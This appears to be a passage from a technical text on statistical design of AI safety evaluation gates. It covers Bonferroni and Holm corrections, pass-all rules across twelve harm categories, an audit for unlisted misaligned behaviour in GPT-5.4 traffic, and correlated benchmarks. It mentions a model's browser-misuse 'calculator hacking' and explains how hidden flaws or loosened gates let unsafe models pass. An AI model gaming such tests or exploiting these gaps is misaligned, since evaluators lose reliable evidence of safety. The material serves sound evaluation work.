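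Whether a list needs a correction depends on how people use it. A company that decided before seeing the list that it cares only about privacy can take the privacy result at its ordinary 5% risk. Someone who relies on every entry, or picks out the entries that look good, needs a correction that covers the whole list. Niehaus and colleagues show why the set of tests corrected together has to match a decision. The chance of at least one error across all the tests behind the FDA's decisions is close to 100%, but a regulator that corrected for all of them at once would almost never approve a new drug.

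### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the total allowed risk equally among the tests. With a total of 5% and twelve categories, each gate is allowed a risk of 5%/12 ≈ 0.42%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false entry is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

For a 1% limit, a category without a harmful output then needs n prompts such that

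$$0.99^{n}\le\frac{0.05}{12}$$

The smallest such n is 546, compared with 299 without the correction. Fewer safe categories also make the list under the stricter gates. If a model has a harm rate of 0.1% in each category, an average of 8.9 categories make the list with 299 prompts per category, and 6.9 with 546.

The number of prompts needed per category grows slowly as categories are added. A clean run needs 666 prompts per category for 40 categories and 757 for 100. Tests that compare two models show a similar pattern. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by about 2.11. On one public leaderboard, ten pairs of models had scores 2 to 5 percentage points apart, and the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs among them from four to six.

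*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on Bonferroni without adding any assumptions. The tester computes a p-value for each category, which here is the chance that a model exactly at the limit would do at least as well, and then goes through the categories from the smallest p-value to the largest. The smallest has to be at most 5%/12, the next at most 5%/11, and so on up to 5% for the last. At the first category whose p-value is above its threshold, the tester stops and lists only the categories before it as passing.

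Suppose a tester runs 600 prompts in each of twelve categories, with a 1% limit. Ten categories have no harmful output and two have one each, which gives p-values of 0.24% for the ten and 1.7% for the two. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.42% for every category, so only the ten pass. Holm's thresholds rise from 0.42% to 1.67% for the ten, then to 2.5% and 5% for the other two, so all twelve pass.

The family-wise error rate stays at 5% even though the later thresholds are more lenient. If m categories are really at or above the limit, then by the Bonferroni argument there is at least a 95% chance that all of their p-values are above 5%/m. When the tester reaches the first of these m categories, all m are still unlisted, so the threshold is at most 5%/m. If all m p-values are above 5%/m, that category misses the threshold and the procedure stops before making a false entry.

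Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four effects are absent, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Holm's method. The gain comes from the four very large effects, which are almost always detected early, leaving easier thresholds for the remaining tests. If a model is near the limit in every category, the two methods give almost the same list.

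Holm's method can't shorten confidence intervals, which matters if a developer publishes upper bounds with the list. In the example with 600 prompts, Bonferroni bounds that hold for all twelve categories together are 0.91% for a category with no harmful output and 1.27% for a category with one. With Holm's method, the developer can state that all twelve rates are below 1%, but can't publish a bound below 1% for the last two categories with the same joint guarantee. A reader who sees "below 1%" next to a bound of 1.27% may suspect a mistake, so the developer should explain which method produced each number.

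The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a more lenient alternative, controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false entries among the categories listed. On the leaderboard data in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, this correction removed no significant difference larger than 5 percentage points. The method suits a researcher who screens hundreds of behaviours for follow-up, but it is less suited to a safety scorecard, because one false entry for weapons could do serious damage even if the other eleven were right.

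### How the same correction can favour unsafe models

Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of wrongly rejecting a null hypothesis. They make the gates stricter under the demonstration rule, where a rejection means the model passes, but more lenient under the non-rejection rule, where a rejection means it fails.

With 299 prompts and a 1% limit, the non-rejection rule allows six harmful outputs, or eight after a Bonferroni correction for twelve categories. A model with a 3% harm rate in one category and no harm in the others passes all twelve gates 21% of the time without the correction and 46% with it. With 100 categories, each corrected gate would allow ten harmful outputs in 299, a measured rate of 3.3%.

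Here the correction protects developers from false fails. A model just below the limit in all twelve categories would fail at least one uncorrected gate about a third of the time, compared with 4% after the correction. But the correction also lets unsafe models pass more often, and a developer could loosen every gate by adding harmless categories to the test. A standard that requires only that results be "corrected for multiple testing" could therefore be stricter or more lenient than one without a correction, depending on which hypothesis each gate has to reject.

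### What twelve gates do to safe models

The pass-all rule needs no correction to protect users, but it fails many safe models. If a model has a harm rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the limit, it passes one running gate 74% of the time. Its chance of passing all twelve is

$$0.74^{12}\approx 3\%$$

On average, the model fails three of the twelve categories, and it fails a different three if the developer repeats the test with new prompts. A developer who doesn't expect this could spend months fixing categories that were never unsafe.

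Larger tests solve most of the problem. The table uses the plans from the section on sample size. Each plan keeps a gate's false-pass risk at 5% or less, so the risk for the whole set is also 5% or less.

| Prompts per category | Harmful outputs allowed per category | Total prompts | Chance of passing all twelve at 0.1% everywhere | Chance at 0.2% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 3,588 | 3% | under 0.1% |
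| 473 | 1 | 5,676 | 36% | 3% |
| 628 | 2 | 7,536 | 73% | 18% |
| 773 | 3 | 9,276 | 91% | 41% |
| 913 | 4 | 10,956 | 97% | 63% |

Increasing the prompts per category from 299 to 773 makes the test 2.6 times as long and raises the 0.1% model's chance of passing from 3% to 91%. The model with a 0.2% rate needs about 1,440 prompts per category, with eight harmful outputs allowed in each, to pass all twelve gates 97% of the time.

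A tester can use the overall target to work out how large a sample each gate needs. For a safe model to clear all twelve gates 95% of the time, each gate must pass it 99.6% of the time, because 0.996^12 is about 0.95. A sample size that gives a 5% or 10% chance of failing a safe model is reasonable for a single gate but too small for each gate in a set of twelve.

These figures assume separate random prompts for each category. If one set of responses is scored for several categories, a single bad response can make the model fail several gates. Failures then tend to occur together, so a safe model's chance of passing every gate is usually somewhat higher than the table shows.

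A developer whose model fails one category may want to retest only that one. If the model is unchanged, the retest counts as a repeated look at that gate. If the developer has retrained the model, all twelve categories need new tests, because training that reduces harm in one category can increase it in another.

### A test for harms that nobody has listed

A gate needs a definition of the harm it measures, so it can't cover behaviours that no one has thought of. Besides making forecasts for 20 known categories, Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate.

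The team sampled about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. An automated audit then searched for behaviours outside the 20 categories, and a separate step checked whether each finding was new. The team assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types.

The remaining question is how common a type must be to appear ten times almost certainly. With a total risk of 5% divided among ten types, each may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is the smallest rate θ that satisfies

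$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{700{,}000}{k}\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{700{,}000-k}\le\frac{0.05}{10}$$

The result is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A type this common would appear an average of 20 times in a sample of this size, and only one such sample in 200 would contain it fewer than ten times. The audit found no new type, so under the two assumptions, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that any new type was rarer than this.

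The assumed maximum of ten types has little effect on the threshold, which would be 0.0022% with a maximum of one and 0.0034% with a maximum of 100. The requirement of ten occurrences matters more. If a single example were enough to recognise a new behaviour, the threshold would fall to 0.00076%.

Dividing by ten is also stricter than this hypothesis requires, for the same reason that the pass-all rule needs no correction. If the hypothesis is false, at least one new type is at or above the threshold, and the team can reach the wrong conclusion only if the audit misses that type. A 5% risk of missing each type would have been enough, whatever the number of types, and would give the 0.0022% threshold. The stricter calculation supports the stronger statement that the sample would contain at least ten examples of every new type above the threshold.

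The assumption of perfect recall is much harder to defend. If the audit recognises only 80% of the new types that appear ten times or more, a new type has at least a 20% chance of going unnoticed, and the 5% guarantee fails. Sampling more conversations helps only if more examples of a type make the audit more likely to notice it.

The only evidence for the audit's recall is that it would have found calculator hacking, the misuse of the web browser described above, if applied to an earlier release. One success in one attempt gives an exact 95% lower bound on recall of only 5%. The behaviour was also fairly common. At the rate later measured for GPT-5.4, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 250 examples, while the test assumes that ten are enough for the audit to find a behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe this evidence as limited.

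A developer could measure recall by planting known behaviours in real conversations, ten examples of each, and running the audit without telling the auditors what to look for. If 59 behaviours were planted and the auditors found them all, the developer could be 95% confident that recall was at least 95% for behaviours of that kind. The planted behaviours would need to be varied and subtle, since auditors who find crude examples may still miss a form of deception that no one has imagined.

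The result also depends on how finely the reviewers divide behaviours into types. If they split 24 examples of one behaviour into three types of eight, none reaches ten, and the audit may miss a problem that exceeds the threshold when the types are combined. The team wrote its rules for dividing behaviours in advance. Writing them in advance prevents reviewers from splitting types to get a good result, but it doesn't show that the rules are sensible.

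Because the sample came from real traffic after release, this test could not have stopped the launch. A developer could do the same calculation before release with simulated conversations. With 200,000 of them and the same assumptions, the threshold would be about 0.01%.

### Many tests of a single requirement

Developers also run several tests of the same requirement, such as a set of benchmarks that all measure whether a model resists harmful requests. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) studies how many of these tests a model should have to pass. Pollanen wants a given share of the cleared models, for example 99%, to be acceptable, whereas the gates above limit the chance that an unsafe model passes.

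The main example has a pool of 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones. An unacceptable model passes any one test 30% of the time, and an acceptable model fails any one test 5% of the time. If the tests are independent and a model has to pass all k of them, the share of cleared models that are acceptable is

$$\frac{10\times 0.95^{k}}{10\times 0.95^{k}+1{,}000\times 0.3^{k}}$$

The share is 97% with seven tests and just over 99% with eight. Eight tests clear an average of 6.6 acceptable models and 0.07 unacceptable ones.

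In practice, a flaw that one benchmark misses is often missed by similar benchmarks too. Pollanen models this by giving each model a hidden trait θ that affects all its results. The score of model i on test j is

$$S_{ij}=\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta_i+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where θ and the random noise ε both follow a standard normal distribution. The model passes the test if its score is above a threshold, which is set separately for acceptable and unacceptable models to give the error rates above. The correlation ρ determines how much of the score comes from the shared trait. For an unacceptable model, θ measures how well its flaw escapes the whole set of tests.

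The number of tests needed for 99% reliability rises very steeply with the correlation:

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed, all of which the model must pass | Acceptable models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The increase comes from a small group of unacceptable models whose flaws are well hidden. At a correlation of 0.5, about 23 of the 1,000 have a θ of 2 or more, and each passes a single test at least 90% of the time instead of 30%. On average, at least nine of them pass all eight tests, about as many as there are acceptable models in the pool. Only a very long series of tests rejects them, and it also rejects most of the acceptable models.

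If the tests are independent, a developer can reject fewer acceptable models by tolerating some failures. With 20 independent tests, a model that passes at least 15 meets the 99% target, and nearly every acceptable model does. Requiring all 20 would needlessly reject 64% of acceptable models. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, even a perfect score on 20 tests gives a reliability of only 86%.

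Pollanen also works through a release decision with 12 benchmarks and 500 checkpoints, 10 of which are acceptable. If the correlation between benchmarks is 0.2, requiring a pass on all 12 gives a reliability of 94% and releases an average of 0.4 unacceptable checkpoints. If the correlation is actually 0.4, reliability falls to 62% and the average rises to 4.3 unacceptable checkpoints. A team that guesses the correlation can therefore badly misjudge how reliable its gate is. It can't get the correlation from public leaderboard scores, because they mix good and bad models, and differences in overall quality make the benchmarks look more correlated than they are within either group.

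These figures come from a statistical model with assumed error rates, not from real release tests, and the largest ones depend heavily on the shape of the normal distribution far from its centre. Pollanen avoids those assumptions by running the gate on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable and computing exact binomial bounds. With a Bonferroni correction, a team can then choose among 20 gates fixed in advance. But in the main example, where 30% of acceptable models pass, certifying 99% reliability would require testing about 221,000 unacceptable models and having none pass. No developer could realistically collect that many, because checkpoints from one training run don't count as independent models.

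Pollanen's tests are imperfect signs of one underlying property, so passing 15 of 20 can be strong evidence that the model has it. Twelve harm categories with separate limits are different, because a pass on the privacy gate provides no such evidence about weapons. If each limit is mandatory, a model that meets eleven and exceeds the twelfth is unacceptable, and Pollanen says such requirements belong in separate checks, all of which a model must pass. Correlation also plays a different role with separate gates, because Berger's 5% cap on false passes holds however the gates are correlated.

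As with a single gate, however, that cap doesn't guarantee that most cleared models are safe. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 unsafe models, each with a harm rate at the 1% limit in one category and no harm in the others, and 10 safe models with a 0.1% rate in every category. Twelve gates with 773 prompts each would clear about 50 of the unsafe models and 9 of the safe ones, so 85% of the cleared models would be unsafe. A developer who screens many poor candidates needs a false-pass risk far below 5% in each category.

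A developer could combine the two methods. It could use Pollanen's calculation to decide how many of its weapons benchmarks a model must pass, do the same for privacy and the other categories, and clear the model only if it meets the requirement in every category.
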